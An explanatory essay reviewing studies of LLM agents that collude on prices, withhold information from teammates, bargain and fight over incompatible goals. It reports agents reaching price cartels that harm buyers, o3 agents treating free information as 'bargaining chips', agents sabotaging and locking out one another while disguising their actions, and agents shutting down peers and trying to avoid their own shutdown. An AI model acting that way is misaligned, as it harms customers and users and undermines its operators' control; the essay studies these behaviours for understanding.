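The Gemini agents of Yao and colleagues cut their output from 5 units to 3.75, the level that maximizes joint profit. How much this reveals about the model again depends on their prompts.

In the companion game, two agents bid for shares of a resource that each values at 2. An agent that bids *x* against a rival's bid of *y* gets the fraction *x*/(*x* + *y*) and pays its bid, so it earns 2*x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*. In equilibrium, both bid 0.5 and earn 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the resource but earns 0.9. However, bidding 0.1 is risky, because the rival could bid 0.35 and earn about 1.2.

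The prompt for this game stated that lower bids would help everyone and described how to cooperate step by step. It called the goal a "low-bid cooperation state" and suggested that agents signal by bidding well below the Nash equilibrium, match a rival that did the same, and punish one that took advantage. Agents with this prompt lowered their bids and ended near the outcome that is best for both. In one run, after bidding 0.1 against a rival's 0.2, an agent calculated that it was still earning more than before and decided to hold its bid and wait for the other to follow.

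These runs are good evidence that agents can carry out a fairly subtle strategy without exchanging messages. However, they provide little evidence of whether the agents would have chosen that strategy unprompted, even though each agent's stated objective was its own payoff.

Yao and colleagues also print a plainer prompt for the quantity game, which sets the goal of the highest total payoff over all rounds and gives no advice on cooperation. Agents with this prompt recognised that the game would repeat, but they changed their output very slowly, and their final output depended on their first moves. Yao and colleagues do not state which prompt produced the quick move from 5 to 3.75, though the speed suggests that it gave more guidance. A prompt that covers several rounds may therefore be necessary for cooperation, but there is only weak evidence that it is sufficient.

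The model's own tendencies are most visible where the prompt leaves something unspecified. When the researchers did not say how many rounds there would be, agents wavered between short-term and long-term play, and the results depended heavily on the model. How information was presented also mattered. Groups of more than two agents cooperated when each could see every rival's choice, but acted erratically when they saw only the total. An agent needs only the total to calculate its own payoff, and Yao and colleagues infer that the models have a built-in notion of fairness that requires comparing individuals. It may also matter that a total does not reveal whether one rival has stopped cooperating or all of them have gradually become less cooperative.

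### Agents that withheld free help

The pricing agents restrained themselves without being asked to. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) reports the opposite case, in which agents failed to help although they had been told to and would have lost nothing by helping.

Ten agents, all running on the same model, worked for 20 rounds. Each started with its own share of 100 pieces of information and always had two open tasks. A task needed four pieces, mostly held by other agents, and earned $10,000 for the agent that completed it. A public directory listed which agent held each piece. Agents could request and send pieces without limit or charge, and a sender kept its own copy. Every agent was instructed to maximise the system's total revenue and to cooperate.

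The obvious best policy is for an agent to ask for every piece it lacks, send whatever others request and submit each task as soon as it is complete. A simple program that did this completed 204 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the eight models, completed 79% as many. OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% as many, compared with 50% for the smaller o3-mini.

A low score could mean that the agents were unwilling to share or bad at asking. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. If software sends all the requests, the agents mainly have to answer them, so a low score suggests poor cooperation. If software answers all the requests, the agents only have to ask and submit, so a low score suggests poor competence. The table gives the tasks completed as a percentage of the program's 204.

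| | Agents do everything | Software asks | Software answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| **o3-mini** | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| **o3** | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| **GPT-4.1-mini** | 6 | 30 | 14 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was willing to cooperate but did it badly, while o3 was capable of cooperating but unwilling. The o3 agents' private reasoning supports this reading. They explicitly discussed withholding information or using it as leverage in about 39% of their recorded thoughts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4 agents never did. One o3 agent wrote that a piece of information would be "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no prices and the agent would have lost nothing by sharing it.

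The evidence that o3-mini withholds information is less convincing. Yadav and colleagues group it with the models that do, but when its agents wrote their own requests, they answered 95% of the requests they received. Their score fell from 50% to 17% only when software sent the requests instead. These automatic requests went out every round to every holder of a missing piece and may have overwhelmed the agents, in which case the test measured more than their willingness to share.

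The researchers then tried three remedies separately: spelling out the best policy in the instruction, paying the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared, and hiding the other agents' earnings, the public messages and the agent's own earlier thoughts. For o3, the bonus raised the number of completed tasks from 34 to about 100, while spelling out the policy raised it to about 63. This suggests that o3's agents were attending to their own earnings despite the order to maximise everyone's, although they could also have inferred from the bonus that sharing was wanted. For GPT-5-mini, spelling out the policy helped more than the bonus, raising the number from 79 to about 157. Its agents may have needed to be told that "cooperate" meant answering their messages. Neither of these two remedies made much difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro or Sonnet 4, which already shared freely.

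A general order to cooperate therefore left a great deal for the model to decide, more than an instruction that named the actions did. The two multi-round prompts of Yao and colleagues differ in the same way.

One experiment hid each agent's earnings from the others to test whether comparison was making agents competitive. Five of the eight models completed at least 20% more tasks with earnings hidden, but Sonnet 4 completed 15% fewer, perhaps because its agents had used the public information to coordinate. The agents also lost access to their own earlier thoughts, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of comparison.

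The paper also reports that more capable models, as measured by ratings on a public leaderboard, were no more cooperative. A comparison of eight models could easily miss a real relationship in either direction. All eight date from 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

These experiments don't support ranking models from selfish to cooperative. GPT-4 avoided price wars with a competitor, and o3 withheld information from its teammates, but no experiment here tested both models in both situations. A model could share information freely with teammates and still compete hard on price, which may be the best combination for customers.

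### Instructions written by an optimiser

People wrote the instructions in all these experiments, but firms can also have software write them. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, another LLM revised the strategic guidance shared by both pricing agents in a market, and its revisions led them to stable collusion. Agents with the optimised guidance coordinated substantially better than agents without it. The guidance also worked in markets that the optimiser had not used, so it contained more than prices suited to one market.

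This makes it less reassuring for a firm to have written an innocent instruction. If harmless-looking phrases can raise prices, a search that keeps the most profitable phrases may find them without anyone intending it. A manager who reads the final text may see only sensible advice about steady pricing, much as the cautious instruction to GPT-4 looked like a plain reminder to protect profits.

However, the shared guidance is an important condition. It resembles a market in which both firms buy their instructions from the same supplier, who improves them for both at once. A firm that optimised its own instruction against a rival with a fixed one might reach a different outcome, since the exploratory agent earned more than the cautious agent when they competed. If both firms then kept revising their instructions in response to each other, prices could fall or return to a high level, depending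 on how quickly each agent punished the other's price cuts.

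## Collusion between sellers' agents

Collusion is coordination between competitors that harms customers or others outside it. Even an agent that pursues only its own firm's profit will hold output down if it expects that breaking the arrangement would lose more later than it gains now. When two firms keep revising their pricing agents in response to each other, the resulting price depends partly on how each agent reacts to a price cut.

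### The condition for a lasting cartel

In the example market, two agents that each make 22.5 units earn 1,012.5 each per period. If A's agent can choose any quantity, its most profitable breach is to make 33.75 units. The price then falls from 55 to 43.75, and A earns 1,139 while B, which still makes 22.5 units, earns 759. As before, the punishment is that both agents permanently make 30 units and earn 900 each per period.

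Let δ (delta) be the weight an agent gives to next period's profit relative to this period's. It reflects both impatience and the chance that the market will end. Keeping to the cartel is worth 1,012.5/(1 − δ) in total, and a breach is worth 1,139 now plus 900δ/(1 − δ) later. The agent has no reason to breach if

1,012.5 ≥ 1,139(1 − δ) + 900δ, so δ ≥ (1,139 − 1,012.5)/(1,139 − 900) ≈ 0.53.

The numerator is the immediate gain from a breach, and the denominator is the profit from a breach minus the profit under punishment. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula for two sellers that set prices, and both must meet the condition.

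A threshold of 0.53 is low, since a firm that discounts the future at 10% a year and sets its output weekly has a δ of about 0.998. Impatience alone would rarely stop such firms' agents from colluding, unless they expected the market to close soon. Even an agent too impatient for the full cartel could join a milder one. If both agents make 27 units, the price is 46, each firm earns 972, and the threshold drops to 0.22.

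The difficulty of detecting breaches is a more serious obstacle. If B notices a breach only with probability ρ (rho), the threshold becomes 126.5/(126.5 + 112.5ρ), which is 0.69 when B notices half of all breaches and 0.82 when it notices a quarter. B can work out A's output from the price when demand is steady, but when demand fluctuates, a low price may mean either that A cheated or that fewer people were buying.

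Larger cartels are also harder to sustain. In the example market, the threshold for δ is 0.57 with three equal firms, 0.61 with four and 0.64 with five. An unequal split gives the firm with the smaller share a stronger incentive to defect. If A makes 24 units and B makes 21, A needs a δ of only 0.38, but B needs 0.76.

A cartel can last when this condition holds, but it may not form, because making 30 units in every period is also an equilibrium, however patient the agents are. To earn more, they have to start cutting output at about the same time and by compatible amounts.

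### With a private channel and without one

Agents can collude most easily by talking to each other. In explicit collusion, they agree on prices or outputs in messages, as the cartels in Vending-Bench Arena did. In tacit collusion, there is no agreement. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) describes its traditional form as companies coordinating prices by watching and matching each other. Messages don't change the cartel condition, because an agent can still cheat after promising not to, but they let the agents settle on a price and on what counts as cheating.

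Anthropic tested pricing agents with and without direct communication in an experiment it reported in August 2026. Three to eight agents competed to sell goods they all bought at the same wholesale price, each aiming to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, the agents began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had explicitly agreed on price floors. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents used a public board of listings to match one another's prices to the penny.

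Anthropic describes both results as collusion, but the evidence for the silent case is weaker. Sellers with the same costs also end up charging the same price when they compete hard, though that price is low. Anthropic's account doesn't give how far the matched prices were above the wholesale price or what happened to a seller that undercut them, and both are needed to tell collusion from competition.

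Anthropic attributes the collusion partly to how alike the agents were. Agents that run on the same model and see similar information tend to make the same choice even when they have many options. In another of its experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently named a code branch "mvp-game-loop". Sellers' agents this similar may arrive at a common price without discussing it.

Similar agents still have an incentive to undercut each other, and they may all do so at once. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Anthropic doesn't report when the agents defected. If they did so near a last round that they knew about, self-interest would explain the result just as well as similarity does.

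### Algorithms that learned to punish

Before LLM agents existed, economists were already studying pricing software that colludes without being instructed to. In the best-known experiment, published in 2020, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of how well each price has paid off in each situation and updates it by trial and error. The situation was the pair of prices from the previous round. Two of these programs learned to charge more than the Nash price in the same market that Fish and colleagues later gave to GPT-4. If one program cut its price, the other cut too, and then both slowly returned to the higher level.

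This reaction was important to Calvano and his co-authors because, following the economist Joseph Harrington, they counted high prices as collusion only if "a reward-punishment scheme" gave firms a reason to keep prices up. Without such a scheme, high prices may only show that the sellers have failed to find a more profitable price.

Later work has questioned whether the programs had such a scheme. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) describes a finding that the same pattern of cuts and recovery can come from strategies that are not equilibria and don't consistently reward or punish. A proper test would check every possible deviation. Researchers have done this for programs that choose between two prices, but with 15 prices there are too many cases. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) argues that the high prices depend on designers coordinating their programs'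 settings. When each designer chooses settings in its own interest, prices are noisy but roughly competitive. According to *Sticky Collusion* (2026), the learned behaviour is also fragile when a new rival arrives, because each program has fitted its strategy to the partner it trained with.

LLM agents don't need thousands of rounds to discover price wars, because their training data describes them. Fish and colleagues showed that concern about price wars led GPT-4 to set higher prices, but this doesn't establish whether the agents would actually start one. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that earlier work on LLM agents had inferred punishment of price cuts indirectly, from correlations between rivals' prices, from what the agents wrote, or from plans implanted in them. If two agents charge the same high price and neither ever cuts it, prices alone can't show what would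 happen if one did.

### High prices without a threat

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows in theory that prices can be high without either a threat or a mistake. It studies two sellers, one of which commits to a learning algorithm before the other chooses how to price. The algorithm has a "no-regret" guarantee, meaning that in the long run it earns about as much as it would have by sticking to the best single price. The other seller can use a rule that ignores its rival's prices, so the rule can't contain a threat. Both sellers still earn a substantial share of what a monopolist would. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) introduced this line of research to a wider audience.

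This can happen when B sets its price by lottery. Suppose production is free, and a buyer who will pay up to 1 chooses the cheaper seller. In each round B draws a random price, which has a 0.37/*p* chance of being at least *p*, for any *p* between 0.37 and 1. A makes the sale when B's price is higher, so by charging *p* it earns *p* × 0.37/*p* = 0.37 on average. A lower price therefore brings A more sales but no more money. If B makes high prices very slightly more likely, A's algorithm learns to charge just under 1. B then undercuts A in most rounds and also earns about 0.37 on average. The buyer pays about 0.74 on average, although competition would have driven the price close to zero. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues report numerical evidence that the sellers can reach at least this fraction of the monopoly price.

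They conclude that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to include such cases. Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, replies that only one of the sellers is behaving uncompetitively, whereas collusion involves the choices of two or more. Hartline and others have proposed a test that distinguishes the two sellers. A seller fails if, across all the rounds in which it charged a particular price, some other price would have earned it more. Whenever B charged 0.40, A was charging almost 1, so B could have made the same sale for more than twice as much. B therefore fails the test, while A passes because no other price would have earned it more. If both sellers passed, prices would be competitive.

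Hartline seems right about the word. A is only responding to the prices it sees, and its algorithm would do the same if B's prices varied for innocent reasons. But the absence of threats is less complete than the title suggests. B could earn almost 1 in the next round by charging 0.99, but it can't do this every round because A's algorithm would learn to charge less. The algorithm doesn't intend this as a punishment, though it still costs B money. The distinction makes no difference to the buyer, who pays 0.74 either way.

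A milder version works without a lottery. In the earlier price-setting market, where each firm charges 25 and earns 675, suppose A's agent commits to a price of 27.14. B's agent then maximizes its profit by charging 25.71, so A earns 686 and B earns 741. Buyers pay both firms higher prices without any threat or agreement between the agents, and B gets most of the extra profit.

### Unequal agents

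Most experiments on collusion use identical agents, but real competitors may buy different software and give it different information. Keppo and colleagues tested several such differences in the market that Calvano and his co-authors used. The main agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Their prompts set δ to 0.95 for patient agents and 0 for short-sighted ones. Each run lasted up to 1,000 rounds but ended early once the prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds. The researchers repeated the main comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, using 5 runs per condition instead of 10. The table gives average prices and, in brackets, how far they were above or below the Nash price of 1.47.

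| | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| **Both patient** | 1.80 (+22%) | 2.31 (+57%) |
| **One patient, one short-sighted** | 1.62 (+10%) | 2.00 (+36%) |
| **Only one sees the rival's past prices** | 1.58 (+7%) | 2.09 (+42%) |
| **Both short-sighted** | 1.47 (0%) | 1.05 (−29%) |

The result on data fits the theory of detection well. In a typical DeepSeek run, the agent that couldn't see its rival's prices stayed at 1.60 and didn't respond when its rival tried higher prices. The better-informed agent noticed this and settled just below that price, at 1.55.

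The result on patience fits less well. An agent with a δ of 0 can't satisfy the cartel condition, so the price should have fallen to 1.47. In a typical run, the patient agent charged about 1.65 and the short-sighted one about 1.60. The best one-round reply to 1.65 is about 1.55, but it earns only 1% more than 1.60, so the short-sighted agent was close to maximising its immediate profit. The patient agent looks more like the firm that committed to 27.14 and let its rival follow than like a member of a cartel. A δ of 0 is also extreme, and few firms would tell an agent to ignore everything after the current round.

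The GPT-5-mini results are weaker evidence that collusion is fragile. Its unequal pairs charged more than the equal DeepSeek pairs. The two patient GPT-5-mini agents charged well above 1.92, the price that maximises joint profit. In the units Fish and colleagues used, a firm earns about 24 when both charge 2.31 and 33 when both charge 2.00, compared with 22 at the Nash price. Making one agent short-sighted therefore lowered the price but probably increased the firms' profits.

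Keppo and colleagues also varied the number of patient DeepSeek agents. They compared all the resulting prices with 1.47, the Nash price for two sellers, which gives increases of 22%, 36%, 11% and 3% for two, three, four and five sellers. But the Nash price falls as more sellers compete, so the next table uses the correct one for each market.

| Sellers | Nash price | Average price | Full cartel price | Rise above Nash |
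|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 1.47 | 1.80 | 1.92 | 22% |
| **3** | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 46% |
| **4** | 1.33 | 1.63 | 2.05 | 23% |
| **5** | 1.31 | 1.51 | 2.10 | 15% |

On this measure, four sellers raised prices as much as two did, although they took nearly three times as long to settle. Five sellers never settled. Their figure of 1.51 is the average of the lowest prices in the final round, so their typical price was higher. Three sellers reached the full cartel price, perhaps partly because it is a round number. More competitors helped buyers, but by less than the original comparison suggests.

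Mixing different kinds of software had a larger effect. When an LLM agent faced a Q-learning program, prices never settled and ended only 2% to 8% above the Nash price. Pairing a larger DeepSeek model with a smaller one slowed the agents down but left the price 21% above Nash. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) finds in a theoretical model that prices can also fall when even one seller stops using an AI agent and sets prices by hand.

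### Models from different developers

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Jun Yeong Lee (2026) mixed models from four developers: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. These were the cheapest models on offer, and Lee set their reasoning to the minimum. Four firms competed for 200 rounds without exchanging messages, and Lee ran each combination of models 20 times. In the table, a cartel gain of 0% means the firms earned the Nash profit, and 100% means they earned as much as a full cartel would. The Nash price is 1.33 and the full cartel price is 2.05.

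| Models running the four firms | Cartel gain | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude only** | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| **Gemini only** | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| **DeepSeek only** | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| **GPT only** | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| **Two Gemini, two Claude** | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| **Two Gemini, two DeepSeek** | 73% | 1.82 | 14 |
| **Two Claude, two DeepSeek** | 33% | 1.56 | 16 |
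| **One of each** | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

The GPT agents earned less than the Nash profit because their prices were usually too high, not because they competed. They kept moving their prices towards their rivals' most recent ones, and buyers ended up worse off than under a cartel. Having two GPT agents among the four agents was enough to keep prices from settling in most markets.

On average, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than markets with a single model. The effect of mixing depended on which models were in the market. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50, whatever their rivals were. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds before these two models more or less stopped changing them. Markets with Gemini started at higher prices and usually settled at higher prices. The market with one agent from each developer came closest to competition. This is the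 most reliable result on mixing, because the effects in the two-model markets could be due to chance after correcting for the number of comparisons.

Lee also recorded how agents responded when a rival undercut them. Gemini and Claude agents cut their own prices about half the time in the first 30 rounds, but only about one time in five afterwards. Yet an agent that dropped its price from 2.05 to 1.50 while the others held theirs would have raised its profit in that round by about 70%. By Harrington's standard, many of these markets may not have been collusive. The agents stopped experimenting and so never learned how rarely their rivals would retaliate. An agent may also hold its price because it expects a price war that its rivals wouldn't start. The evidence is not conclusive, because Lee counted any undercut of a cent or more, and an agent that ignores a small cut might still respond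 to a large one.

In four of the 20 runs with only Gemini agents, the price stayed at 3.00, which hurt customers and left each firm with less than half the Nash profit. The agents described this outcome as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

The firms that raised the price didn't gain the most from it. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini's agents charged 1.85 and DeepSeek's 1.79, and the six-cent difference moved about a quarter of the possible cartel gain from each Gemini firm to a DeepSeek firm. Across the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Lee reports the same order in markets with one firm using each model, although Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek there. An investigator who looks for the most profitable seller could easily pick one that never led a price rise.

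*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* found that when several firms of unequal size competed, agents for large and medium-sized firms held output below the Nash level, while those for small firms produced about the Nash amount or more. A small firm then benefits from the higher price without giving up sales. The agents also chose how much to invest in lowering their firms' costs, and these choices were much closer to optimal than their output choices. The paper takes this as a sign that the agents could optimise and held output down for other reasons. That is plausible, but investment is an easier problem because its effect on a firm's costs doesn't depend on rivals.

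### High prices and poor trading

Agents that trade badly can produce prices that look collusive. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated a classic 1962 experiment with LLM agents in place of people. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers could each trade one unit per round by posting offers that everyone saw. In a competitive market, six units would change hands at about $2.00. The human traders came close within five rounds, averaging $2.03.

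No group of agents got as close, though those running on GPT-5.4 mini came nearest, ending at a price of $2.13 and achieving 91% of the possible gains from trade. Agents on the larger GPT-5.4 completed only two to four trades per round. They kept improving their offers by one cent and often reached no deal. Gemini 3.1 Pro agents traded at about $2.24 in the last round. Someone who saw only that price, or only the one-cent undercuts, might suspect a sellers' cartel, although the buyers' agents were just as free to hold out.

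Keppo and colleagues first checked that their DeepSeek model could learn the best price for a seller with no rival, and it came within 1%. That price is about 1.80, which is also the average that their two patient agents charged, so an agent that ignored its rival might have charged the same. But their short-sighted agents charged 1.47 in the same market, which suggests that the patient ones were responding to more than their own demand. The strongest evidence of collusion is still an explicit agreement, as in Anthropic's experiment, or proof that a rival responds to a price cut.

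### Cooperation that buyers gain from

Competitors' agents may have good reasons to work together. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) counts an outcome as collusion only if the agents earn more, and a third party ends up worse off, than at the Nash equilibrium. The firms that shared delivery lorries did not collude under this definition. Buyers' surplus rose from 1,800 to 1,922 because the firms kept competing and passed on part of the saving.

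If the firms shared lorries and also fixed their output, the price would be 53.50 and buyers' surplus would fall to 1,081. No saving on delivery or production could compensate buyers for the cartel, because even if production were free, a cartel would charge 50, more than the 40 that buyers pay now.

A price can rise without harming buyers, however. Suppose the two agents agree on a common standard, so that each firm's parts fit the other's machines, and buyers value every unit at 6 more than before. If the firms then compete, each makes 32 units, the price rises from 40 to 42, and each firm earns 1,024, more than it would from a cartel without the standard. Buyers pay more per unit but are still better off, with a surplus of 2,048. Shared lorries or a common standard raise profits by lowering costs or improving the product, and the firms sell more, whereas a cartel raises profits by selling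 less.

The two also differ in whether a firm can gain by breaking the agreement. A firm that leaves the lorry scheme goes back to paying 10 per unit, so it has no reason to leave and the others don't need to threaten it. A cartel member can always gain for a while by secretly selling more. This difference is only a rough guide, because useful joint projects can also tempt firms to cheat, for instance by neglecting the lorries they share.

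A useful joint project can also make a cartel easier to run. Firms that share lorries can see how many units each other ships. If this lets A's agent notice all of B's breaches instead of a quarter of them, the weight B must give to next period's profit for the cartel to hold drops from 0.82 to 0.53. The agents could avoid this by having an independent haulier make the deliveries and keep each firm's volumes private.

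## Conflict and truces between agents with incompatible goals

Firms that share lorries can both get what they want, and so can the members of a cartel, at their customers' expense. But some agents have goals that they cannot all achieve. If two firms each tell an agent to lease the only empty warehouse near a port, one agent will fail, even if they deal with each other politely.

### Real clashes and accidental ones

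The two firms at the port would both still want the warehouse after learning about each other, so their interests conflict. Telling them about the clash would only give them time to prepare for a dispute. Often, though, only the instructions conflict. Suppose two managers at the same company, each unaware of what the other is doing, tell their agents to move the same customer database to different suppliers. The agents can't both succeed, but once the managers learn of the clash, they would probably settle on one supplier in a short phone call.

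Agents sometimes fight even when all of them could succeed. *System Card*, a Hacker News discussion thread, quotes Anthropic's description of an accident with Claude Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards. Agents were solving maths problems, and a fault sometimes started several of them in the same folder, where they shared files and a limit on their use of a service. Many shut down the agents they were sharing with and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Some wrongly concluded that a filter on their reasoning was stopping them. Nobody had designed the situation to produce a fight, though Anthropic had seen this happen only once.

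### Why capable agents fight

*When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) is about future AI systems far more capable than today's. It calls a conflict costly if everyone involved would have preferred some other outcome. Suppose the warehouse lease is worth $100,000 to each firm, and both claim to have signed first. A lawsuit costs each firm $20,000 and gives each an even chance of winning, so each expects $30,000 from suing. Instead, one firm could take the warehouse and pay the other $50,000. Any payment between $30,000 and $70,000 leaves both better off than a lawsuit, so it is puzzling that capable parties would ever sue.

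Clifton and colleagues build on the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 explanation of why rational states go to war. Apart from a few implausible cases, they trace costly conflict between rational parties to private information, an inability to commit, or miscoordination. A preference for conflict makes each of these causes more dangerous.

Private information can lead to a fight when one side doesn't know how well the other would do in it. Suppose B has either a weak legal case, with a one-in-four chance of winning, or a strong one, with a three-in-four chance. After costs, a weak B expects 5 from a lawsuit and a strong B expects 55. A thinks the two are equally likely and can make one final offer. Offering 55 always avoids the lawsuit and leaves A with 45. Offering 5 leaves A with 95 if B is weak, but a strong B refuses, and A then expects only 5 from the lawsuit. The low offer is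 worth 50 to A on average, so A makes it. Half the time B is strong, and the firms go to court and waste 40 between them.

B can't prevent this by saying that its case is strong, because it would say so even if its case were weak. B would have to prove it, and the proof might include something that A could use against B. Clifton and colleagues suggest that advanced systems could let copies of themselves inspect each other and report back only what the two sides need to reach a bargain.

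An inability to commit can lead to a fight even if both sides have full information. Suppose the firms can't pay each other, so they toss a coin for the warehouse. Each expects 50 from the toss, more than the 30 it expects from a lawsuit. But the loser of the toss gets nothing if it concedes and still expects 30 if it sues. The toss settles the dispute only if something binds the loser, such as a deposit of more than 30 that it would forfeit by suing. According to *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Fearon found prizes that can't be divided a less convincing reason for war, since the two sides can usually compromise or draw lots. That argument holds as long as the loser will respect the draw.

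Current agents may keep their word more often than this theory assumes. In *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), people and LLM agents played a game in which each player raced towards a secret objective and could make private, non-binding deals with rivals. The agents were significantly more reliable partners than the people. They also accepted deals without a counteroffer 67.6% of the time, compared with 56.3% for people. Prompts that changed how the agents negotiated raised their win rate from 22.2% to 32.7%, so they had probably lost some games because of how they usually negotiated. The agents that broke price truces in Vending-Bench Arena were much less dependable, which suggests that reliability varies with the model and the situation.

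Miscoordination can cause a fight between parties that are very good at keeping commitments. Suppose that payments are possible again, and that each agent commits in advance to a minimum of either 40 or 60. If both choose 40, they split the remaining 20. If both choose 60, no deal is possible and they go to court.

| | B insists on 40 | B insists on 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **A insists on 40** | 50 and 50 | 40 and 60 |
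| **A insists on 60** | 60 and 40 | 30 and 30 |

If A thinks B will probably insist on only 40, A expects to do better by insisting on 60. If each agent thinks this about the other, both insist on 60, and each firm can expect 30 instead of 50. The firms end up in court because both agents keep their word, even though neither is hiding the strength of its case.

A taste for conflict shrinks the range of deals that both sides prefer to a fight. If each agent subtracts half of the rival's gain from its own firm's gain (θ = −0.5), it values the lawsuit at 15 and needs about 43 from a deal, so the acceptable range narrows from 30–70 to about 43–57. If each agent instead maximizes relative profit (θ = −1), an even split is only as good as a lawsuit, and no deal is better for both. Clifton and colleagues warn that training could select for such tastes, much as Schaffer argues that competition among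 firms selects for spite.

The easiest problem to fix with a better-written goal is a preference for conflict that comes from the instruction, because the firm can ask for profit instead of a lead over its rival. A better-written goal can also reduce miscoordination by naming a fallback such as arbitration, but only if the other agent has a matching instruction. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) tests prompting and fine-tuning as ways to give an agent a substitute goal for threats to target instead of its real one.

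Wording helps less with problems of private information and commitment. An instruction can allow an agent to show its firm's legal file, but the other side still has to check that the file is genuine. An instruction can also order the agent to honour a coin toss, but the firm can rewrite the order after losing. Partial improvements might even make things worse. Clifton and colleagues point out that more credible commitments could encourage parties to commit to carrying out threats more often, which could increase the total damage.

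### Three agents and one backend

Anthropic tested what agents do when their instructions are incompatible, after observing something similar in real use. Three agents running on the same Claude model each had their own machine. A fourth machine ran an application's backend (the part users don't see), written in Python. One agent had to migrate the backend to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model and watched the agents for four hours.

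All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage each other's work while protecting their own. They shut down each other's programs, locked each other out of the shared machine and disguised what they were doing. The sabotage became more aggressive over time.

The agents' first assumption was wrong, but the evidence was ambiguous. An agent whose new version keeps disappearing can't tell from that alone whether a saboteur removed it or a colleague's agent is following its own orders. Once the agent retaliates, the other one has real evidence of hostility. The agents also had administrator rights on the shared machine, so whichever locked out the others first could win. This gave each a reason to strike before talking, much like a country that attacks because it expects its neighbour to grow stronger.

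Some episodes ended by force, when one agent took away the others' access. In others, all but one agent gave up, all three agreed to a truce, or the conflict was still going on at the end. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes (about 118 of 120). Most episodes with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

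Mythos 5 was less peaceful than the 98% figure suggests. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, an agent ended the conflict by force and only later restored the others' access and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that models better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating and can take forceful action more quickly.

Anthropic says the older models failed partly because they were repeatedly unable to consider what the other agents were trying to do. Agents that recognised that the others had conflicting orders could often stop fighting, which suggests that mistaken beliefs caused much of the escalation. But learning about the other orders didn't settle which language the backend should use, so the agents that stopped fighting must also have been willing to give something up.

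*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*, a blog commentary on the experiment, points out that the researchers created the conflicting tasks and granted the administrator rights themselves. The results therefore provide evidence of how such a conflict develops, but little evidence of how often one would start in practice. Each agent was also a Claude model facing copies of itself. Agents from different developers might find it harder to predict or trust each other.

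### A queue with too many requests

In another experiment, Anthropic gave agents goals that were compatible but depended on a scarce resource. The agents had to get jobs through a shared system with limited bandwidth, and they had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

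A simple model shows why each agent might do this. Suppose ten agents each request a place once a second, and the system picks one request at random whenever it has room. Each agent gets a tenth of the places. If one agent starts asking 30 times a second, it makes 30 of the 39 requests and gets 77% of the places, while each of the others gets less than 3%. When the others copy it, each agent gets a tenth again, but the system now receives 300 requests a second instead of 10. If it can handle only 100 a second, it may accept fewer jobs than before.

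No agent in this model has the goal of harming another, and all ten would do better if each asked once a second. A single firm running all ten can solve the problem by putting that limit in every instruction, but if the agents work for ten different firms, a firm that limits only its own agent loses its place in the queue. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on rules, but says its success would depend on the agents' prompts and motivations and on the AI model's tendency to collaborate. An agent could still break the agreed limit, so the owner of the queue may need to enforce one.

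### Whether a truce can be disloyal

In many of the successful truces in the migration experiment, the agents cleaned up the damage, apologised in notes to each other, explained the conflict and asked a human to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent admitted that it had "behaved badly" and said that its peers had acted with integrity.

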